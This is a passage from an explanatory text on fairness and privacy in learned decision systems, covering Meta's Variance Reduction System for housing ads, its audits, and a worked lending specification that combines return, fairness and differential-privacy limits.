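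Meta trained one controller for sex and another for race, and a fixed rule combines their votes. A tie means no increase, so the bid rises only if both controllers vote to raise it. Suppose an advertisement has reached too few men and too few White users. When a White woman appears, the race controller votes to raise the bid and the sex controller doesn't. In the version that can also lower bids, the published rules imply that the bid then falls, although she belongs to an underserved racial group. Timmaraju and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the characteristic with the larger variance, but weighting the votes equally worked better.

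### Learning from totals

The controller's reward depends on how many showings go to underserved groups. To protect individual users, the system updates its counts only after a batch of k showings, so the reward also arrives once per batch:

R = −Σ_g (change in count_g) × sign(v_g),

where v_g is the group's share of showings minus its eligible share at the start of the batch. If an advertisement has reached too few women, and 7 of the next 10 showings go to women, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4, apart from privacy noise.

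It is impossible to tell from a single total which seven users were women. The training method uses a neural network to predict a value for each showing, and adjusts the network until the sum of the predictions in each batch matches the observed reward. Over many batches, the network learns which patterns of user activity tend to appear in batches with higher rewards. The training data came from a simulator in which bids went up or stayed the same at random. The team kept only batches in which every bid was increased and led to a showing. It also added a copy of each batch with the direction of the variance and the reward reversed, so that each group was underserved as often as overserved in the training data.

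Within a batch, the controller's choice for one user does not affect which users come next or the variance reported to it. The best policy therefore maximises the immediate reward, as in the one-step decisions about loans and tutoring. After training, the policy stays fixed.

Meta's activity summary excludes any input that directly contains or derives from sex or race. However, the controller can change the mix of viewers only if the remaining inputs help to predict those characteristics. Suppose that an advertisement underserves women and that users with a given pattern of activity are women 80% of the time. The average reward for showing it to one of them is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a well-trained controller raises the bid. It has in effect learned which users are probably women without receiving a label for any individual user.

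The reward does not include the advertiser's costs, the total number of people reached or the legal limits. Fairness is the controller's objective, whereas in the Seldonian methods it was a constraint. The controller has no specified failure probability, no safety test and no equivalent of No Solution Found. The legal check takes place outside the controller, after the advertisements have run, using reports that Meta prepares every four months.

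### Estimating race and adding noise

Users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method from the RAND Corporation that combines US census figures on surnames and postcodes. In its basic form,

Pr(race | surname, postcode) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(postcode | race).

Suppose that 50% of people with a certain surname are White, 40% are Black and 10% belong to other groups, and that a Black American is four times as likely to live in a given postcode as someone from any other group. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood of living there gives 0.5 for White, 1.6 for Black and 0.1 for other groups, so a person with that surname and postcode has a 73% chance of being Black. Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability passes 50%, so it would count everyone with that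 surname and postcode as Black and be wrong about a quarter of the time.

A higher threshold makes the assignments more accurate but leaves more people unassigned. Guidehouse tested a threshold of 60% on invented users and advertisements to see how much the choice matters. The share of advertisements within 10% by race was 1.4 percentage points higher than in Meta's calculation at 50%. Most of that gap came from privacy noise, which only Meta's calculation included. Without noise at either threshold, the gap was 0.4 points.

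The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ_priv)) / ε,

and Meta adds it to each group's count in each batch. With ε = 0.5 and δ_priv = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 showings. The noise in a running total grows with the square root of the number of batches. If a batch has 30 showings, an advertisement with 300 has a typical error of about 31 in each group's count, or a tenth of all its showings. At 30,000 showings the error is about 306, or 1%.

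These values are illustrative, because Meta has not published its own. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta disclosed neither ε nor the batch size, even to the reviewer, although a later Guidehouse report states that the agreement with the Justice Department defines the privacy parameters. The formula assumes that one record changes a count by at most 1, so the guarantee covers a single showing of an advertisement and is weaker for a user who sees the same advertisement 20 times.

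Noise usually makes delivery look less fair than it is, because random errors make two similar mixes look more different. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of the compliance reviews, measured this effect on invented data. Noise raised the average variance by race from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of advertisements within 10% from 96.0% to 85.3%. Over 30 runs on identical data, the measured variance of one advertisement ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. In a later set of invented data, noise barely changed the average. On average, noise makes the targets harder for Meta to meet, and it gives the controller a less reliable signal about which groups it has underserved.

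### Simulations and live tests

Timmaraju and colleagues first tested the system in a simulator that reran logged auctions with changed bids. They then ran a two-week experiment with a control group on Meta's platforms. The table shows how much the share of advertisements with a variance above 10% fell relative to the control group.

| | By sex | By estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, increases only | 84% | 51% |
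| Simulation, increases and reductions | 92% | 68% |
| Live test, increases only | 54% | 30% |
| Live test, increases and reductions | 76% | 54% |

The paper gives only relative reductions, so it doesn't show how common large variances were without the system. For example, if 30% of advertisements had exceeded the limit by race, a 54% reduction would leave about 14% above it.

The live results are worse in every row. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of serving real users and to a simulator that does not fully reproduce the auctions. The live test provides much stronger evidence than the marketing and sepsis studies because real people saw the resulting advertisements. But its results cover only variance, not what advertisers paid or how many different people saw each advertisement.

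### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as the independent reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Imana and colleagues report that Meta pays for the reviews. Every four months, Guidehouse received counts of each housing advertisement's showings by group, recalculated the variances and compared the results with the targets. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), dated October 30, covers May to August of that year and reports the highest compliance figures of the three periods below. The table includes only advertisements with more than 1,000 showings.

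| Delivery variance | January–April 2023 | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, at most 10% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| By sex, at most 5% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| By estimated race, at most 10% | 77.2% | 82.3% | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| By estimated race, at most 5% | 56.7% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 61.0% |

Lower interim targets applied in the first period, and Meta met those too. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to the last decimal place in all three periods, which confirms Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse could not check the counts themselves, because it worked from the same totals as Meta and had no records of individual users or showings from the real system.

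To test the earlier steps, the firm invented a data set with a million combinations of surname and postcode and 1,000 advertisements, and ran it through Meta's software. Meta's race estimates matched the firm's to within about 0.02% for each group. This is good evidence that the software carries out the agreed method, but it cannot show how often the method assigns real users to the wrong race.

The exercise also uncovered a fault in Meta's sampling. For a large advertisement, Meta measures a sample of up to 6,000 users instead of the whole eligible audience. In late 2023, only about 73% of samples had the requested size, and an automatic alert that should have reported the shortfall had not done so. Guidehouse recalculated compliance assuming that every advertisement with a sample below 385 users had broken the limits. This changed the result by at most 0.13 percentage points over the full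 period, which is less than Meta's smallest margin above a target, 1.2 points.

Guidehouse chose 385 because a sample of that size estimates a single share to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. This is a common standard for surveys, but a 5-point error is as large as the stricter variance limit. A full sample of 6,000 has an error of about 1.3 points, and unequal weights increase both errors. In the invented data, sampling errors tended to make Meta's results look worse. At the 5% limit for race, 58.3% of advertisements passed when Meta used samples, compared with 61.3% when Guidehouse used the whole audience. Sampling errors are therefore unlikely to have made Meta pass overall when it should have failed, but they make the result for an individual advertisement less certain.

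### Paired advertisements

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system with tools available to any advertiser. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switches on the Variance Reduction System, and once without the declaration. Meta's rules forbid undeclared housing advertisements, so the team advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead.

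The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Meta tells advertisers where viewers live but not their race, so for the tests of race, the researchers took Black voters from some regions of the state and White voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their region. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and was shown about 1,500 times on average. With six advertisements, two characteristics and three separate audiences for each, there were 36 pairs.

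Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without the system, so there was less to correct.

The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the copies with the system switched on. This is partly circular, since it assumes the system reaches its target on average. Another measurement supports the estimate. Meta found accounts for a larger share of the White voters on the lists than of the Black voters, so the matched audiences were about 43% Black, close to the 42% average in the results.

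Copies of an advertisement with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per 1,000 people reached was 12.0% higher. Because the budgets were equal, these are two measures of the same effect. The measured differences include the effects of any other changes Meta makes when an advertiser declares a housing advertisement. The two copies also ran on different audiences, to avoid competing with each other, so they may have faced different rival bids, though repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem. Larger or longer campaigns might have different costs.

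Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the advertisement for the hair product, which they expected would, without correction, reach mostly Black women. In four of six pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared, which is levelling down, as in the tutoring example.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets. The hair advertisement went to Black users 43–44% of the time when declared as housing, 55–60% when declared as employment or credit, and 60–65% with no declaration. That test used one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests the voluntary version corrects much less than the housing version.

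### Showings instead of people

The settlement's formula counts how many times an advertisement is shown, so showing it repeatedly to one person counts the same as showing it to many people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If half the eligible audience is women, the advertisement's variance is zero. They recommend counting the people reached in each group instead.

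The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, whatever its size, so Meta could in principle meet them by correcting the small advertisements and leaving the largest ones alone. To estimate the effect, Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political advertisements with a total of 1.3 billion showings, assuming that housing advertisements vary in size in a similar way. Leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements, as the 10% limit for race would allow, exempts 79% of all showings, compared with about 19% if the advertisements left out are chosen at random. The compliance percentages alone could not rule out that Meta favours small advertisements, though the calculation does not show that it does. The researchers propose separate targets for small and large advertisers, and a check by the reviewer on which advertisements miss the limits.

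The targets do not prevent levelling down either. The researchers suggest also requiring that the system not reduce an advertisement's total showings. That would not protect each group, since showings could fall for one group while rising for another. A stricter requirement would set a minimum number of people reached in each group, like the minimum savings rate in ELF.

### Splitting the budget

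Imana and colleagues tested whether fairer delivery has to cost more. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

Balancing the audience therefore does not have to raise the cost, at least for small campaigns. Splitting the budget is also easier to explain to an advertiser than a learned multiplier. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal showings, because some groups cost more to reach. The number of campaigns also grows quickly as more characteristics are added. The researchers present the method as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished replacement.

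Privacy is a greater obstacle. The experiment took each person's race from voter records, while Meta's system used estimates and noisy totals, so the comparison favours the split budget. Housing advertisers could not use the method themselves, because the settlement bars targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta do the splitting for them, using the race estimates it already makes. Meta would then have to assign each user to a racial group before deciding which campaign could reach them, whereas its present design uses race estimates only in noisy totals.

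### The end of the settlement's term

Court oversight was scheduled to end on June 27, 2026, and Meta had agreed to meet the final targets and report on compliance every four months only during the settlement's term. Meta may keep running the system after that without a court order, as it did for employment and credit advertisements. Without published targets and reviews, however, outsiders would have to rely on tests like the paired advertisements to learn whether housing advertisements still reach the people eligible to see them.

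## Putting performance, fairness and privacy into one specification

Meta's legal targets stayed outside its learned controller. A bank that wants to replace its lending policy could instead write all its requirements into one specification before training starts. Suppose the new policy must earn at least as much as the baseline b, its approval rates for groups A and B may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the algorithm must be differentially private for the applicants in the records. The problem is then to

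maximise E[J(a(D))] over algorithms a, subject to

Pr(J(b) − J(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr(|p_A − p_B| − 0.05 ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Pr(a(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(a(D′) ∈ E) for all neighbouring D and D′ and all E.

Here p_A and p_B are the approval rates under the policy a(D). A safety test can check the first two limits, and returning No Solution Found counts as meeting both. The last line restricts the algorithm, so the designer has to prove that the algorithm satisfies it.

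### Dividing the failure probability

If two confidence bounds have probabilities of at most δ₁ and δ₂ of being wrong, then by Boole's inequality the chance that at least one is wrong is at most δ₁ + δ₂. A bank that wants 95% confidence that both bounds hold can therefore set δ₁ and δ₂ to 0.025 each. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) splits its allowed error probability in the same way when an audit has to compare two kinds of error rate.

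The equal split is stricter than necessary when the algorithm tests a single candidate that must pass both tests. An unacceptable policy breaks at least one limit, and the algorithm returns it only if it passes the test for that limit. With both tests at 0.05, the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy with probability at most 0.05. But the bank must divide δ among candidates if it tests several on the same data, and between the bounds if it wants to publish both with the claim that they hold at once. The calculations below use the equal split unless otherwise noted.

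### Why 10,000 applicants are too few

Suppose the bank has held back 10,000 applicants for the safety test, 500 of them in group B. It scores each application 0 for a default, 0.5 for a refusal and 1 for a repaid loan. The old policy made its decisions partly at random, and no importance weight w exceeds 2. The average of (1 − w)R then estimates the old policy's return minus the new policy's, and each term lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2√(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.027, so the new policy passes if its estimated return is at least 0.027 higher than the old policy's.

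The fairness test needs no repayment data, because the bank can run the new policy on the held-out applications and count whom it approves. But its precision depends mostly on the 500 people in group B. If each group's interval may fail with probability 0.0125, its half-width is

√(ln(2 / 0.0125) / 2n),

which is 7.1 points for group B and 1.6 for group A. The margin on the gap is their sum, about 8.8 points. If the observed gap is 2 points, the true gap could be as large as 10.8, and the bank cannot certify that it is below 5. It would need a margin of 3 points, which takes about 85,000 applicants with the same mix of groups.

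Better statistical methods reduce that number considerably. The table assumes approval rates of about 40%. Its last two rows use the full 0.05 for the fairness test, which is valid for a single candidate.

| Bound on the gap | Margin with 10,000 applicants | Applicants needed if the observed gap is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one interval per group, δ₂ = 0.025 | 8.8 points | about 85,000 |
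| Hoeffding, applied to the difference, δ₂ = 0.05 | 5.6 points | about 35,000 |
| Normal approximation, applied to the difference, δ₂ = 0.05 | 3.7 points | about 15,000 |

The normal approximation is much safer here than for rare medical disasters, because a sample of 500 people will contain many approvals and many refusals. But the bank still has too few applicants.

Some audits instead require evidence of unfairness before they refuse to certify a model. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the groups fare equally and certifies a model if the confidence interval for the gap between them contains zero. With a margin of error of 8.8 points, a bank with an observed gap of 8 points would get a certificate. Collecting more data would make the bank more likely to lose it, because the interval would narrow. The procedure can detect clear unfairness,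 but it does not show that the gap is small.

### A safety test that protects its own applicants

A pass-or-fail result alone can reveal information about one person. Suppose a policy passes only if it approves at least 190 of the 500 test applicants in group B, and an attacker knows that it approves 189 of the other 499. If the bank adopts the policy, the attacker can conclude that it approves the last applicant too, and may be able to infer a minimum income for that person. The probability of a pass is 1 if the policy approves the last applicant and 0 otherwise, so the test is not differentially private for any value of ε.

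The standard remedy is the Laplace mechanism, which *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* (2025) defines as adding random noise to the result. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the result, divided by ε. One person changes the count above by at most 1, so the scale is 2 people at ε = 0.5. The policy then passes with probability 50% if the last applicant qualifies and about 30% if not, a ratio of e^0.5.

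One person can change group B's approval rate by at most 1/500, so the noise has scale 0.004 at ε = 0.5 and 0.04 at ε = 0.05. This calculation treats the group sizes as public, so it does not hide which group an applicant belongs to. A bank that wants to hide group membership must also add noise to the group sizes.

The confidence bound has to allow for the noise, or a lucky draw could let an unfair policy pass. Laplace noise of scale s exceeds s × ln(1/η) in absolute value with probability η. If the bank splits each interval's failure probability equally between sampling error and noise, the results are as follows.

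| Privacy parameter for the approval rates | Margin with 10,000 applicants | Applicants needed if the observed gap is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 8.8 points | about 85,000 |
| ε = 0.5 | 11.5 points | about 111,000 |
| ε = 0.05 | 30.7 points | about 216,000 |

The noise added for privacy shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of applicants, whereas sampling error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The noise therefore reduces accuracy a great deal in a small test and much less in a large one. Once the bank has added the noise, it can compare the result with the limit without weakening the privacy guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) relies on the same rule for language models. Only the reward model needs private training, and the system can then use it to rank answers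 without weakening the guarantee.

Each test applicant also affects the return estimate, so the privacy parameters of the two tests add up. With 0.5 for each test, the total is ε = 1. Candidate selection uses different applicants, so it can have its own ε of 1 without raising anyone's total above 1. It could use a method such as *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025), which trains neural-network policies and protects whole histories.

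A bank that fails the test may keep adding applicants until it passes. The stopping time then depends on the data and can itself leak information. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) found strict differential privacy difficult to achieve for such sequential tests. The paper proposes a weaker version that protects privacy on average over data drawn from a known distribution, but a bank does not know the distribution of its applicants.

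Other researchers have combined privacy with hard constraints in planning problems. In *Guaranteed Feasibility in Differentially Private Linearly Constrained Convex Optimization* (2024), the limits of a constrained Markov decision process depend on sensitive data, and the private solution must still satisfy them. Privacy reduced the value of the policy by 18.35% at ε = 2 and by 9.45% at ε = 3. *Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) extends this to sensitive coefficients in the constraints. These methods take the planning problem as given, so the bank would still need its safety test to guard against errors in the estimates.

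### Certain fairness and private learning

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, reported that differential privacy can prevent a classifier from having exactly equal error rates in two groups, even if the learner knows the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof and proved a stronger result. If an algorithm is differentially private with δ_priv = 0 and guarantees even approximate fairness with certainty, it can return only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer.

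Suppose an algorithm returns some policy with probability 0.9 on a set of 10,000 records. Under ε-differential privacy, replacing one record can divide that probability by at most e^ε. Even after all 10,000 records are replaced, the probability at ε = 0.5 is still at least 0.9 × e^(−5,000), which is tiny but not zero. An algorithm that promises fairness with certainty may therefore return a policy only if it would be fair in every possible population. But for any policy that approves some people and refuses others, Agarwal constructs a population in which it is unfair.

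This result does not apply to the bank's specification, which allows a failure probability of 0.025, far larger than e^(−5,000). Cummings and colleagues also showed that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability. According to *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024), later private and fair algorithms use this relaxation to avoid the conflict. The theorem is a good reason not to promise certainty, but it does not show that privacy and fairness are incompatible in practice.

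### Unequal accuracy under private training

A more practical conflict arises in training. The usual private method, DP-SGD, computes an adjustment to the model from each example, caps each adjustment's size and adds noise to the total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this method on images of handwritten digits after cutting the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500.

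| | Accuracy on 8 (500 examples) | Accuracy on 2 (full set) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 99% |
| Private training, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average adjustment from 8s was more than four times as large as that from well-represented digits, so capping the size of adjustments removed more of it. The cap alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%, but most of the loss came from combining the cap with noise, even at an ε that gives almost no privacy protection.

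Similar gaps appeared for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Group size was not the only cause. In a set of nature photographs, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare.

The bank's fairness limit would not prevent this problem, because it applies only to approval rates. A private policy could approve 40% of both groups but choose well in group A and almost at random in group B. Creditworthy people in group B would then lose loans to people who go on to default. To prevent this, the bank must also limit the gap in error rates between the groups, which requires repayment data and uses more of the privacy budget ε.

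*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that, in some settings, an algorithm that is both private and accurate overall must be less accurate for minorities. Very strict privacy can restore fairness but reduces accuracy.

To reduce the gap, *FairDP* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate copy of the model on each group and averages the copies after every step. Group B then has half the influence, although it makes up only 5% of the applicants. The paper reports that fairness measures improved by more than 65% on average over existing methods, while accuracy and similar measures fell by less than 4%. But the algorithm divides each group's noisy adjustment by the number of people in that group's batch, so with the bank's proportions and equal sampling rates, the noise in group B's copy would be 19 times as large as in group A's.

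In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) identified trade-offs that appear only when an algorithm must be private, fair and accurate at once. They found that these trade-offs can be milder if the classifier may use group membership when it makes decisions, but the law may bar a bank from doing so.

Privacy can sometimes support fairness. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) derives fairness bounds from hiding the group label in a system's input. If changing only the label can change the approval probability by at most a factor of e^0.1, an applicant with a 40% chance of approval would have at least a 36% chance with the other label. This protects the label when the decision is made, but it does not protect the training records or equalise outcomes between groups that differ in income or other inputs.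 According to the paper, privacy for those other inputs can make unfairness worse.

Fairness methods can also affect privacy. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) cites evidence that they can make data leakage more unequal between groups, and that private training can make it less unequal. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) treats the effect of common fairness methods on leakage as an open question, so a bank should not assume that a fairness constraint is harmless to privacy.

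### Private and fair reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Few studies cover systems that learn from their own decisions. One of them, *Fairness and Privacy Guarantees in Federated Contextual Bandits* (2024), claims to be the first to combine fairness and privacy in bandit problems, but it defines fairness in terms of the available actions rather than groups of people.

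Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *DP-NCB*, studied a trial that chooses one of k drugs for each of T patients. They measure fairness between patients by

μ* − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T)^(1/T),

where μ* is the best drug's expected reward and μₜ is the expected reward for patient t. If the best drug scores 0.8 and half the patients get one that scores 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean in this formula is 0.4. The measure therefore penalises a trial that sacrifices some patients for others.

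Their algorithm first assigns drugs at random and then favours the drug with the highest optimistic estimate, which it widens to allow for privacy noise. The bound on unfairness is of the order of

√(k log T / T) + k(log T)² / (εT),

so the privacy term shrinks faster than the other. The published constants are very cautious, though. With two drugs, a million patients and ε = 0.5, the random phase ends only when some drug's count of patients times its estimated reward reaches about 810,000. Each drug goes to about 500,000 patients, so the whole trial would be random even if one drug always worked. The measure also does not compare groups, so the lending bank could not use it for its 5-point limit.

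Recent theory has reduced the performance loss from privacy in systems that make many decisions in a row. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) proves a regret bound whose main term grows as K^(3/4) in the number of runs K, as it does without privacy, while the largest privacy term grows as K^(5/8). The ratio of the privacy term to the main term therefore falls as K^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many runs. The result does not include a fairness constraint.

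Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) address fairness between groups, but not privacy, in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*. They set a minimum reward for every combination of personal characteristics without checking the combinations one by one. Their basic method returns a random mixture of policies that meets the minimums on average, so a single policy in the mixture may fall far short of them. They correct this by counting only violations, so that a surplus under one policy cannot offset a shortfall under another.

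### An impossible specification or too little data

If the bank's algorithm returns No Solution Found, the bank can use the observed approval gap to estimate roughly whether more applicants would help, because the margin on that gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. These figures use the first method in the earlier table, without privacy.

| Observed gap | Applicants needed |
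|---|---|
| 0 points | about 31,000 |
| 2 points | about 85,000 |
| 4 points | about 767,000 |
| 5 points or more | no number, unless the estimate falls |

When one candidate fails, another policy might still pass, so the bank has to consider the best policy available to tell whether the specification is impossible. Suppose its baseline is the only policy with the highest possible return, and approves 52% of group A and 31% of group B, as policy 1 did in the earlier lending example. Every policy that brings the gap below 5 points then earns less than the baseline. No policy can meet the limits on both return and fairness, even with more data or a larger ε.

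A weaker baseline makes it easier to satisfy performance and fairness constraints together. In an experiment on income data, *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* started from a random policy with an average reward of about 0.50 for both sexes. Training for reward alone raised the averages to 0.902 and 0.737, which widened the gap from 0.003 to 0.165. A policy that may use sex could mix the trained and random policies for the higher-scoring group until its average fell to 0.737. This would close the gap and keep both groups well above the baseline, but the higher-scoring group would get less reward than under the trained policy.

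The bank can look for a conflict by turning a limit into the objective. Eaton and colleagues do this for their minimum reward. A minimum of zero is always possible in their problem, and maximising the minimum gives the highest level that every group can reach. The bank could search for the highest return among policies with a gap below 5 points. If the upper confidence bounds on return for all of those policies lie below the baseline's lower bound, the specification is very probably impossible for that set of policies. The bounds must hold for all the policies at once, as they did for the 27 insulin policies.

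This search uses applicants' data, so a published diagnosis needs its own share of the privacy budget ε. The bank can also run the whole procedure on simulated applicants for whom it knows an acceptable policy exists. If the algorithm finds no policy with 10,000 simulated applicants but finds one with 200,000, sample size is the likely problem. If it succeeds with 10,000 only when the privacy noise is turned off, the noise is the problem.

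An exact fairness requirement can make a useful classifier impossible, even without a performance baseline or a privacy requirement. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that, for some populations, any classifier with exactly equal opportunity is no more accurate than a trivial one. Allowing some difference between groups may help, which is one reason to write "within 5 points" instead of "equal".

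The bank may also be unable to get more data from its existing practice, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, and it often has few records from groups it used to exclude. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, separate the uncertainty caused by missing data, which further observations can reduce, from the randomness in repayment that would remain. They suggest approving more applicants about whom the model is unsure. In their simulations, this improved fairness measures without reducing the lender's return. They also warn that random approvals may treat similar people differently and could break anti-discrimination law.

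### Who decides which limit gives way

Thomas and colleagues leave the choice of limits to the user, which works when a doctor sets a limit for a patient. Here the user is a bank, and its fairness and privacy limits protect other people. The bank can reasonably accept a lower return, because it bears the loss. But it has a financial interest in relaxing the fairness and privacy limits, so a regulator or court should set minimum requirements for them, as the settlement did for Meta's advertisements.

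The conflict between fairness and privacy remains, and neither is the bank's concern alone. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) gives a fairness regulator its own objective, which in one experiment is the difference in how much accuracy two classes lose to privacy. This makes the smaller class's loss of accuracy visible, but someone must still decide how much is acceptable. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, recommends examining privacy, fairness and usefulness together, because most earlier work looked only at the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. In the bank's case, a regulator could ask what approval gap and return are achievable at several values of ε, calculated on public or invented data.

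Engineers should decide before the safety test which limit to relax if no policy meets them all. If they see that a policy has failed and then raise the tolerance from 5 points to 12, the original δ no longer applies, because the new limit depends on the test data. They would need data from new applicants, and reusing any applicant's data would further reduce that person's privacy. The specification can state, for example, that if no policy meets all the limits, the bank will accept a return up to 3% below the baseline's.

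The specification should also state what happens if no candidate policy passes. In the lending example, group B would still face the baseline's 21-point gap while the bank collects more data. A regulator could limit how long this lasts, or require the bank to change the baseline in another way, such as by having people review refused applications.
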